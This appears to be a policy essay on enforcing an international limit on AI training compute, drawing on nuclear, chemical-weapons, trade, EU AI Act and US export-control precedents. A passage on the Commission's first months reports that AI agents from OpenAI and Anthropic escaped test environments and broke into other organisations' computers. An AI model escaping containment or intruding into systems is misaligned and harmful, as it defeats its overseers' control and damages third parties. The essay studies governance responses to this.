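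An AI inspection body can't stop a government from using force or from citing a finding to justify it, but it can prepare for losing access by keeping the hashes, weekly totals and chip lists outside the inspected country. When inspectors return, they could compare the site with these records, although they couldn't learn from them what the chips did in the meantime.

The June 2025 vote also shows how much the voting rule matters. The IAEA's Board decides most questions by a majority of those voting for or against, so the 11 abstentions did not count. The resolution would have failed if it had needed two thirds of all 35 members (24 votes) or if China had held a veto. If a finding stood unless a majority of the whole Board rejected it, the three opponents would have needed 15 more votes to block this one.

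### Who may name the culprit in Syria

Governments initially limited inspectors in Syria to establishing whether somebody had used chemical weapons. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which started in 2014, had no mandate to say who had. Syria had agreed to the mission on those terms. The restriction made cooperation easier, but it left the most important question to governments that already disagreed about the answer.

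In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The investigators blamed Syrian forces for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for two attacks with mustard gas. The Council had to renew their mandate every year. On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed an extension, arguing that the Council should first read the investigators' report on the sarin attack in Khan Shaykhun. The report came out two days later and blamed Syrian forces. Russia called the investigation flawed, partly because the investigators had not visited the site of the attack, and vetoed two more extensions in November, after which the investigation closed.

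Some of Russia's criticism deserved an answer, since a site visit can reveal things that laboratory samples and interviews can't. But the veto ended the investigation without producing a better one. A government that can veto the inspectors' mandate can stop their work without refuting their evidence.

In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention bypassed the Council by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Such decisions need two thirds of the votes cast, and no member has a veto. The team that examined the Ltamenah attacks was set up under this mandate, and a year after its first report the members suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW. Syria had let the Fact-Finding Mission into the country several times, but it refused to admit the new team. The team's power to name culprits probably contributed to the refusal, though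 relations had also deteriorated by then.

Inspectors might prove that 20,000 chips at a data centre performed a forbidden run in March, only for the operator to blame a customer and the customer to blame a hacker. If the inspectors' mandate covers only whether the run took place, the decision body has to judge these claims without an investigation. Inspectors should therefore be required to say who controlled the chips, as far as the evidence allows. Their mandate should also be permanent, with a budget fixed for several years, so that nobody can end an investigation by refusing to renew the mandate.

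### Choosing a decision body for AI compute

Critics of separation often blame it for delay. The dates of these cases suggest that combining the functions isn't enough to make a body fast:

| Case | Interval | Days | Runs the example site could finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2025 | Inspectors' report to the Board's finding | 12 | 0 (83% of one run) |
| North Korea, 1993 | Formal request for access to the Board's finding | 51 | 3 |
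| Lingen, 1990 | Company's notice to the Commission's sanction | 77 | 5 |
| Dounreay, 1991–92 | Stocktaking to the Commission's warning | 95 | 6 |
| Iran, 2005–06 | Board's finding to its report to the Security Council | 133 | 9 |
| Iran, 2005–06 | Board's finding to the first UN sanctions | 455 | 31 |

The comparison is rough because the intervals cover different stages. But Euratom took 77 days in a case with undisputed facts and no handover to another institution, while the IAEA's Board once needed only 12 days after receiving a report. The longest delays came after the Board had found a breach. A decision body for AI needs a deadline for each stage and a rule for what happens if it misses one.

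An expert panel could meet the shortest deadlines if enough members were on call to decide within hours. Governments might appoint engineers and judges to it for fixed terms. It would have more power than the EU's scientific panel on AI, which can alert regulators but not decide for them. Governments could still appoint loyal members or ignore the panel's orders. A court offers stronger guarantees of a fair hearing, but it usually takes longer and needs a way for both sides to contest secret evidence.

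| Design | Main advantage | Main risk | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused: the inspection body also decides | No handover between institutions | Inspectors become prosecutors and may avoid findings with heavy consequences | A national regulator supervising companies, with a court for appeals; very short emergency pauses |
| Separated, with a political board | The governments that must carry out a measure have agreed to it | Vetoes, bargaining and delay | Breaches by states; lasting measures, such as a stop to chip supplies |
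| Separated, with an expert panel or court | Reasoned decisions without a vote by interested governments | States may ignore it or fight over appointments | Disputed facts, the meaning of the rule and urgent halts |

For an international rule on training runs, it is probably best to have a panel make the urgent decision and a political board make the lasting one. In the March example, the panel would have 12 hours to decide whether the evidence supports the finding and whether to halt the run, which leaves about a day before the site reaches the limit. The panel could also decide whether two customers' jobs count as a single run, since that is a question about the rule rather than foreign policy. The board would then have two weeks to choose a longer measure. If it failed to agree, the halt would stay in force until the operator gave inspectors the evidence they requested.

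A three-day halt is also cheap enough for the inspection body to order by itself if the panel can't meet in time. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost the example site about $2.9 million, compared with $1 billion for the penalty in the earlier example. Since a mistake would do much less harm, inspectors could reasonably act on weaker evidence. The panel should review every such halt within the three days, and the operator should receive compensation if the inspectors had no reasonable grounds for ordering it.

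The US and China would probably still demand a veto on the board. The MIRI draft already gives each of them a veto over lasting changes to the training limits. If either can also block decisions about its own companies, those companies have little reason to fear anything beyond the halt. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither the accuser nor the accused may vote on whether to stop a challenge inspection. If the board adopted the same rule, the US couldn't veto a measure against an American operator, but a US ally could still vote on its behalf.

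## From a finding to binding action

A veto protects an accused country only if the board has to vote before a measure takes effect. If the measure takes effect unless the board votes to stop it, the country's allies have to win that vote, which is much harder than blocking one. The treaty therefore has to specify what follows a finding when governments do nothing.

### Five links between a finding and a measure

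| Link | Voting rule | Precedent | If governments do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | None | The NTSB's accident reports | Nothing follows |
| Referral at discretion | A majority can pass the case on | The IAEA's Board and the UN Security Council | Nothing follows |
| Duty to decide by a deadline | 30 of 51 members, within 96 hours | Inspection requests under the test-ban treaty | The request fails |
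| Measure applies unless members stop it | A large majority, or every member, must vote against it | EU budget fines, WTO rulings | The measure applies |
| Measure applies at once | None beforehand, review afterwards | Emergency orders by the US aviation regulator | The measure continues |

Publishing a finding can hurt a company that depends on customers and investors, but a secret state project has neither. A deadline helps only if missing it has a consequence. Under the test-ban treaty, if the council can't agree within 96 hours, it has in effect refused the inspection.

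The best-known reversal of this default is in trade law. Under the GATT, the agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), governments adopted a dispute panel's report only by consensus, so the losing country could block it. Since 1995, WTO members have had to adopt each report unless they all agree to reject it, a rule known as reverse consensus. The winning country has no reason to agree, and members have never rejected a report this way. The same rule applies when the winner asks permission to retaliate, usually with higher tariffs, against a loser that hasn't complied.

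Governments could still block rulings under reverse consensus. The United States refused to agree to new judges for the WTO's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few to hear new cases. A losing country could then appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. Even with a strong voting rule, an AI treaty needs a way to keep the seats on its panel filled, for example by letting judges stay until governments agree on their successors.

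Reverse consensus also leaves governments no practical way to stop a bad ruling, because the accuser can always refuse to join them in rejecting it. A reverse majority lets governments block a decision without the accuser's vote. Under rules the EU adopted in 2011, a fine that the European Commission recommended for a eurozone country with an excessive deficit took effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejected it within ten days. In the first test, in 2016, the Commission recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal, knowing that its recommendation would probably stand. It had economic reasons for leniency, but the case fits the earlier argument that automatic consequences make the people who trigger them more cautious.

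The strongest link between a finding and binding action requires no vote. In an emergency, the US Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately. Such an order is tolerable because another agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), can review it quickly. The airline has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether there really was an emergency, and the NTSB has five days to answer.

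### The Iran snapback

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal used a reversed vote to get round the veto in the UN Security Council. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. Any participant could bring the sanctions back by alleging "significant non-performance". The participants were Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the US and the EU. The full procedure takes up to 65 days:

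1. For 15 days a joint commission of the participants tries to resolve the complaint.
2. For another 15 days their foreign ministers consider it. A three-member advisory board can give a non-binding opinion alongside the ministers or instead of them.
3. The commission has five days to consider the board's opinion.
4. If the dispute continues, the complaining state notifies the Security Council, which starts a 30-day clock. If no member has submitted a draft resolution to keep the sanctions off within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
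5. If the Council hasn't adopted such a resolution when the 30 days end, the old sanctions return automatically.

The sanctions stay off only if at least nine of the Council's 15 members vote to keep them off and no permanent member vetoes. Any permanent member can therefore restore them with its veto.

France, Germany and Britain notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They pointed to Iran's stock of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit, according to *Iran* (2025), an analysis by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. They had offered Iran an extension if it restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the US. During the 30 days, Iran reached an agreement with the IAEA on resuming inspections, but the agreement set no deadlines and nobody could check its implementation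 before the period ended.

On 19 September the Council voted on the resolution to keep the sanctions off. South Korea submitted it as that month's president, then abstained. Four members voted in favour, nine against, and two abstained. A week later China and Russia tried to delay the deadline until April 2026 and lost by the same margin, as Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reported. The sanctions returned the following evening in New York.

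The outcome depended on reversing the question. If the Council had voted on whether to impose sanctions, the same nine members could have provided the nine votes required, but Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution.

The reversed vote didn't settle whether the three European states had the right to trigger the snapback. Iran's foreign minister had argued in July that they had broken their own promises so badly that they were no longer participants in the deal, which made any use of the snapback "null and void". Russia added that they had not first exhausted the 35-day dispute procedure, which they had started in January 2020 and then suspended. The US had met a similar objection in August 2020, when most Council members dismissed its attempt to use the snapback because it had left the deal two years before. A reversed vote can put a measure into legal force without making every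 state carry it out, and Security Council Report mentions analysts who expected China and Russia to obstruct the committee and expert panel that oversee the sanctions.

An AI treaty can avoid the first two disputes by specifying who may start the procedure, whether a state that has broken the treaty keeps that right, and whether a suspended complaint counts later. It should also require an inspectors' finding to trigger the procedure, whereas in the Iran deal one participant's allegation was enough.

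The bargain that made the snapback acceptable will be harder to reproduce. Russia and China gave up their veto for ten years, after which the Council was to drop the Iranian case. Russia's ambassador praised the arrangement's "reliable filters" for disagreements, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The Council also had old sanctions to restore, whereas a treaty on AI compute would have to create an equivalent, such as access to chips that participants keep only while they comply.

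### Measures suited to compute

| Measure | Time to take effect | At the example site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | An hour | Costs about $1 million a day at rental prices | The partly trained model survives |
| Sealed chips | About a day | With 15,000 chips sealed, the other 5,000 need 58 days for a run of 10^25 FLOP | Inspectors must return to check the seals |
| Withdrawn licence | Immediately, for declared runs | The operator can't lawfully start another large run | Little effect on someone who never applied |
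| Stop to chip supplies | Months | The site stops growing | Installed chips keep working |
| Fine | Months or years | At least $800 million to deter the run | A government may pay it |
| Trade limits | Months or years | The whole country loses sales | They hurt firms that did nothing wrong |

Only a halt or seals can stop a run in progress. The other measures make the next run less attractive or more difficult, so a decision body will usually need one measure of each kind.

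A halt is easy to reverse because training software regularly saves the state of the model. If it saves every hour, an innocent operator loses at most an hour's work plus the waiting time. But someone could also smuggle a saved copy off the site and finish a forbidden run elsewhere. If inspectors stop the run after 9 × 10^24 operations, 90 per cent of the forbidden training is already done, and 1,000 hidden chips could finish the rest in 29 days. The halt order should therefore include sealing every saved copy on the site.

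Inspectors can also slow a site without switching it off. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the MIRI draft from If Anyone Builds It, would let the inspecting agency restrict the speed of the links between chips, the rate at which chips calculate and the number formats they use. At the example site, slow links between groups of 400 chips would leave most customer services running while making a large run impractical. The same text requires chips to stay off whenever inspectors can't be sufficiently sure what the chips are doing. This gives operators a strong incentive to cooperate, but honest operators will often receive a finding of "unable to verify", so slowing the links would be a fairer first response.

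Withdrawing a licence has more effect when other companies must check it. If cloud providers are barred from renting chips to unlicensed developers, a developer that loses its licence also loses access to every declared data centre. An operator that owns its chips and trains in secret loses much less.

Cutting off a site's chip supply sets it back because frontier training runs keep growing. If the compute they use keeps doubling every six months, then after one year a site without new chips will need four times as long to complete a frontier run. However, it can still complete a run of 10^25 FLOP every two weeks. Smuggling and a domestic chip industry also weaken this measure.

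The fine in the table assumes, as before, that a run is worth $200 million and has a one-in-four chance of leading to a measure. The fine therefore has to exceed $200 million / 0.25 = $800 million. Fines suit private operators better, because a government that ordered the run could reimburse the company.

Trade limits put pressure on the government instead. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies or AI projects, for their oversight of AI. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. A country could lose its certification if it failed to regulate its developers properly, and might have to enforce both trade limits to stay certified.

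Aviation offers a partial precedent. The US regulator rates other countries' safety oversight, and airlines from a country that fails can't open new routes to the US. This works because airlines want access to American airports and a plane's country of registration is easy to establish. It is much harder to tell whether somebody used an uncertified AI model to design a washing machine, so customs officials would probably begin with cloud services and AI software.

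Certification would make compliance a condition of trade, which a snapback requires. But it suits persistent failures of national oversight better than a single hidden training run. The threat of exclusion is also least credible against the largest markets, because the US or China could retaliate against every country that excluded it. A small exporter would find it costly to lose access to both.

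### Enforcement in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The council, initially just the US and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of the technical body, who serves four years and can serve a second term. The technical body tracks chips, coordinates checks on their use and proposes changes to the limits. The council can remove its head at any time, and each council member can veto its decisions. The two members also pay its regular budget, so either could weaken it by withholding money.

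A dispute starts when one state notifies another of a concern. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the accuser isn't satisfied, it can ask the council for help, including a challenge inspection. The state concerned must grant access within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection, although both sides have to approve the inspectors. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The council has no deadline for any of its decisions.

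The procedure could work well against a country that neither council member wants to protect. Suppose instead that the example site is American and China makes the accusation:

| Step | What the draft requires | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a declared run above 10^22 FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | China or the US |
| Pausing a monitored run | A decision by the technical body | The US, by veto |
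| Challenge inspection | Consensus on the council | The US |
| Determining a violation and choosing a measure | Consensus on the council | The US |
| Protective action by China | "Credible evidence", in China's own judgement | Nobody |
| Ruling that China's action was unjustified | Consensus on the council | China |

China can veto a declared run by an honest American developer, but the US can also veto every collective response to a dishonest one that starts without permission. A pause order would hold until the US vetoed it, which might take only hours. The draft reserves the consensus rule for "proactive" decisions without defining the word, so China could argue that a ruling on a past violation isn't proactive. MIRI's own summary, however, describes the council as working by unanimous consensus.

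Scher and colleagues chose a small council so that decisions would be quick and power would reflect "underlying geopolitical realities". They also rely on the two states to watch each other, and in effect on deterrence to settle disputes between them. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both states, so China would probably know a good deal about the American site and could impose its own trade restrictions or visa bans without going through the council.

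An earlier draft had a 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. Most decisions, including those on challenge inspections, needed only a majority, so the US could lose a vote about its own data centre. That is better for enforcement but gives both powers less reason to join. Barring the accused from voting, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections, wouldn't fix the two-member council, because the accuser would then decide alone. Both governments might find it easier to accept a panel that decides on short halts, chosen the same way as the three access referees.

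#### The resort to force

The draft makes protective actions a last resort. They must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, follow other steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The acting state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. Other parties agree not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that, whatever a treaty said, states would use force against a project they considered an existential threat, and that explicit rules strengthen deterrence and limit abuse.

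Critics object to the legal basis of the MIRI draft, which relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. A reader of AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-member that hasn't attacked first. The reader also rejected Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent because no treaty had authorised it. The draft allows action against non-members too, who never agreed to give up their right to retaliate.

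Some proposals would deter a race to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rival projects. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, call such threats "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. However, a threat can be both defensive and coercive, and calling it either doesn't establish how much evidence a state needs before it acts. The draft requires only "credible evidence". If a state treated a single alarm as credible evidence, then at the error rates assumed earlier, about two in three of its attacks would hit an innocent site.

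The possibility of force would also make inspectors more cautious. If they think a wrongful finding is 999 times as bad as a missed breach, because it might lead to an airstrike, they will want to be 99.9 per cent sure before they sign. States may also hesitate to declare their data centres, because a complete declaration would give an attacker a list of targets. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in declared sites partly because that makes them easier to disable.

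Precedents for the use of force include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the attacks on Iran in 2025. In both cases, inspectors lost access. Using force against another nuclear power might also itself cause a catastrophe. An AI treaty can't abolish the right of self-defence, but it can exclude force from the measures its board may order or recommend.

### Slow procedures and fast runs

The next table compares these procedures with the example site. The last column assumes the best plausible speed used earlier.

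| Procedure | Days | Runs of 10^25 FLOP at normal speed | Runs at best speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO dispute without an appeal (target) | About 365 | 25 | 63 |
| Snapback, all stages | 65 | 4 | 11 |
| Snapback as used in 2025 | 30 | 2 | 5 |
| MIRI draft: explanation, then access to the site | At least 6 | 0 (41% of one run) | 1 |
| Panel decision after a finding, as proposed earlier | 0.5 | 0 (3% of one run) | 0 (9% of one run) |

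A 65-day procedure is fast enough for uranium sanctions, but too slow to stop a two-week run. Enrichment plants are difficult to move, and the sanctions are meant to last for years. Shortening the procedure to 14 days wouldn't help much with the run, because detection and the finding would already have taken 13 days.

Inspectors can calculate how long they have:

time left = (limit − operations already performed) / operations per day

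In the March example, a day and a half remains after the finding if the operator continues at normal speed. If the operator switched to the best plausible speed at that point, only 14 hours would remain. A panel that took 12 hours would leave two hours to deliver the order and stop the chips.

An interim measure is necessary whenever the decision body needs more time than is left. If inspectors don't know how many operations the site has performed, they should count all unverified chip time as training.

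The same calculation shows which sites this power needs to cover. Detection and the finding take 13 days and a snapback takes another 65, for a total of 78 days. In that time, about 3,700 chips could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP at normal speed, or 1,500 chips at the best plausible speed. A treaty with a 65-day procedure therefore needs interim measures for any site, or group of connected sites, above about 1,500 H100-equivalents. If governments lowered the limit on runs to 10^24 FLOP, that threshold would fall to 150.

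### Ordering an interim halt

A three-day halt costs the example site about $2.9 million. If governments put the harm from a completed forbidden run at only $200 million, the earlier rule for weighing mistakes would justify a halt whenever the chance of a breach was above 2.9 / (2.9 + 200), or 1.4 per cent. After any single alarm, the chance of a breach would be above that threshold.

Halting a site after every alarm would still be unwise. The 200 sites in the earlier example produce about 24 false alarms a year, and halting a site for three days each time would cost innocent operators $69 million if every site were as large as the example site. Customers might also lose services they depend on. A second, independent test takes six hours and removes nearly all the false alarms. The example site, running at top speed, could complete about 4 per cent of a forbidden run in that time, so inspectors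 can usually wait for the result.

The powers could then grow with the evidence:

| Interim order | Who can give it | Evidence needed | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve all logs and saved models | Any inspector on duty | One alarm | Until the case closes |
| Slow the links between groups of chips | Head of the inspection body | Two independent alarms | 3 days |
| Halt the run | Head of the inspection body, if the panel can't meet in time | Two independent alarms | 3 days |
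| Continue or order a halt | The panel | A finding | 14 days, then until the board decides |
| Hold new chip deliveries | The panel | A finding | 30 days |

The head of the body shouldn't be able to renew a three-day halt, because a series of short orders could become a penalty that nobody had approved. If the inspectors haven't completed a finding after three days, the panel could extend the halt once, by another three days, on reasonable grounds.

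The last halt in the table has no fixed end because, if it expired while the board still couldn't agree, a guilty operator would be released by default. But an open-ended halt could trap an honest operator that has lost its records and can't clear itself. The panel should therefore review the halt every 14 days and offer a way to restart. At the example site, the operator could accept slow links between groups of 400 chips and resume serving customers while the case continued. An operator that wants the chips only for ordinary inference should find this acceptable.

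Neither council member should be able to veto an interim halt. The US and China may insist on a veto over lasting penalties, but an interim halt lasts only a few days, and no one loses chips or is found at fault. If they insist on a veto over halts too, the inspection body can document a violation by either of them but can't interrupt it.

### Appeal and compensation

The operator needs a way to appeal to someone who had no part in the halt order. Most international organisations are immune from lawsuits in national courts, so the treaty has to create an appeal process. A workable process would give the operator the evidence and reasons within an hour of the halt, leaving out only details that could expose a whistleblower or an intelligence source. Three appeal judges, none from the accusing or accused country, would see the full file.

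The operator would have 48 hours to object, and the judges would have five days to rule. Both deadlines match those in American aviation. The judges would decide whether the halt was justified on the evidence available when the panel or the head of the body ordered it. A full appeal on the facts could take another 30 days. The halt would stay in force throughout unless the judges lifted it.

There is a good case for compensating operators that inspectors halted on reasonable grounds and later cleared, as well as those halted without such grounds. Otherwise, an innocent company bears the cost of protecting everyone else. The payment could equal the rental price of the idle chips plus any penalties the operator owed its customers. It should exclude losses the operator caused itself, for example by failing to declare a stress test.

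Compensation for wrongful halts should come from a separate fund, so that inspectors don't have to choose between admitting a mistake and paying their staff. If the second test leaves only 0.24 false alarms a year, wrongful three-day halts would cost the fund about $0.7 million a year in lost rental time. If half the false alarms have a cause that misleads both tests, the cost would rise to $35 million a year. Spread over four million chips at 200 sites, the higher figure is less than $9 per chip a year, for chips that cost around $31,000 each. A wrongful halt that lasted as long as the full snapback procedure would cost $62 million at the example site alone, which gives the fund's contributors a reason to insist on quick decisions.

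## Inspection powers and penalties in existing EU and US law

The EU's AI Act and American export controls both already connect some evidence about compute to binding decisions, though neither lets an inspector halt a training run. A company's duties under the AI Act depend on how much compute it used to train a model, while decisions under the export controls depend on how many chips a customer uses and where that customer has its headquarters.

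### The EU's powers over large models

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Under Article 52, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that limit, or of learning that it will. Developers book their chips long before a large run, so they usually know in advance that a model will pass the limit. But a provider that waits until then could give notice after the run has ended. The notice brings further duties under Article 55, such as testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents, but it isn't a request for permission.

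Suppose the operator in the example wants to sell its model in the EU and never notifies anyone. Five articles could then come into play:

| Article | Who acts | Power | Use against the March run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Scientific panel | Sends the Commission a "qualified alert" about a specific risk or a model that meets the criteria for systemic risk | Warn that a model seems too capable for its declared compute |
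| 91 | Commission | Demands documents and information | Ask for the FLOP total and the records behind it |
| 92 | Commission, or experts it appoints | Evaluates the model, if necessary with access to its source code | Find out what the model can do |
| 93 | Commission | Requires the provider to comply, reduce risks, or restrict or withdraw the model | Keep the model off the EU market |
| 101 | Commission | Fines the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Punish the missing notice |

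The panel consists of 60 independent experts who serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. It must ask the Commission to demand documents for it. It can only warn the Commission, which may act on an alert but doesn't have to. Because the Commission investigates, decides and fines, this is a fused model like Euratom's. The Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change its amount. An order to withdraw a model stays in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it, whereas the Lingen plant could delay its order just by appealing.

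Access is the weakest part of the EU's enforcement process. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a power, in Article 75a, to inspect a provider's premises and interview people there. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the Act, can use this power when it investigates certain AI systems, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. To investigate the model itself, the office relies on document requests and evaluations. It has no meters in the data centre where the model was trained, so it depends largely on the provider's own total for the computing operations (FLOP) used in training.

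The fines also deter large companies more than small ones. In the earlier calculation, a fine had to exceed $800 million to deter a run worth $200 million. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover reaches that amount only if the company's turnover is at least about $27 billion. A company with a turnover of $1 billion would risk a fine of about $30 million, although losing access to the EU market might cost it more.

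### The Commission's first four months

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The AI Office sent its first requests for information that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

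The AI Office then turned to incidents from the summer, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, convened the scientific panel on 9 October. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the AI Office sent its questions because the panel advised it to, though this advice may not have been a formal alert under Article 90. On 6 November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. It had their replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

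On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company over the incidents.

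The example site could finish a run in the 18 days between the November questions and the replies. The comparison is imperfect because the Commission was asking about past incidents, but the Act gives it no separate, faster procedure for stopping a run in progress.

The incidents also show the limits of relying on companies' reports. Virkkunen told reporters that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so penalties for false reports wouldn't solve this problem. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses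 that build products on someone else's model.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Act could also cover the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

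This dispute matters even more for a rule on training runs, because training always comes before release. On the official's reading, a model that the developer keeps in-house triggers no obligations, however large the training run. The Act may not reach a developer that never intends to offer its model in the EU. An inspection body therefore needs a rule that applies when training starts, wherever the developer plans to sell the model.

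The Commission also has to consider Washington's reaction. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to add to the tension. The Commission negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so if it fined OpenAI, it would also have to deal with any American tariffs that followed.

### American controls on renting chips

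US law regulates compute by controlling chip exports. In October 2023 the export-control agency BIS barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly mention renting, so Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips appeared free to rent them in foreign data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this gap to the sudden growth in chip imports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

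The rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 is meant to close the gap. It took effect three days later as an interim final rule, which means that it already applies while BIS collects comments. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

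990 × 16 = about 15,800

The H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but they are half as long, so its score stays the same. BIS therefore avoids the argument about number formats that a FLOP limit causes. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the threshold corresponds to about 750 H100s.

A supplier has to find out who owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the data centre's operator can't or won't tell it, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. An inspection body could use a similar presumption against an operator that withholds its logs. Data centres that work as a single pool count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a job between them.

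The rule also applies to chips already installed. If a data centre starts using them for a restricted customer, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that served such customers before the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions" (quoted in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). It is unclear what happens to a data centre that applies before the deadline but has not received a licence by then. An AI treaty should settle such questions in advance.

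None of this limits the size of a training run. The next table compares three ways of using the example site, assuming that it is outside the US and that the remaining chips have no restricted users:

| Use of the site | Licence needed under the threshold? | Run above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 800 chips to answer customers' questions | Yes | No |
| A Chinese company rents 700 chips and trains one model for 14 months | No | Yes |
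| An American company uses all 20,000 chips to train a model for 16 days | No | Yes |

BIS checks who gets the compute, so it has little reason to ask how many operations a customer performed. But it has some interest in what a customer trains, because if a company from an unrestricted country rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, that can count as access for the Chinese company. A supplier would need to know something about the customer's work to discover such an arrangement.

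The legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that a company providing computing capacity wasn't exporting anything. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clearer authority over cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. But BIS now claims that its 2023 wording already covered some rentals, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Those companies could reasonably reply that BIS had told them otherwise. A treaty on AI compute should state from the start whether it covers the use of chips as well as their sale.

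Other American rules would give an inspection body useful records. Under the November rule, suppliers can ship to American companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a licence if they report each month who received which chips, how many and when. They must also name the parties' ultimate parent companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These reports resemble the transfer notices proposed earlier, but cover only some buyers and can arrive a month after the shipment. For certain chips sold to China, a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires an independent laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves the US. The laboratory can check what the chips are, but not how the buyer later uses them.

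### Inspections and sanctions by BIS

BIS officials visit foreign buyers before approving a licence or after a shipment, to check that the buyer is genuine and the goods are where they should be. They usually need the host government's cooperation, as in their visit to Megaspeed with the Singaporean police. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts to place the company on its Unverified List, which removes some exemptions from licensing. After another 60 days, it starts to move the company to the Entity List. Companies on that list generally can't receive controlled American goods without a licence.

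The example site could complete eight runs in those 120 days. But an AI rule should copy one feature of the policy, its fixed consequence for refusing access, which applies without proof of what the refusal was meant to hide. That consequence can be hard on a company whose government blocks the visit against the company's wishes, so the AI rule should let such a company offer inspectors another way to check.

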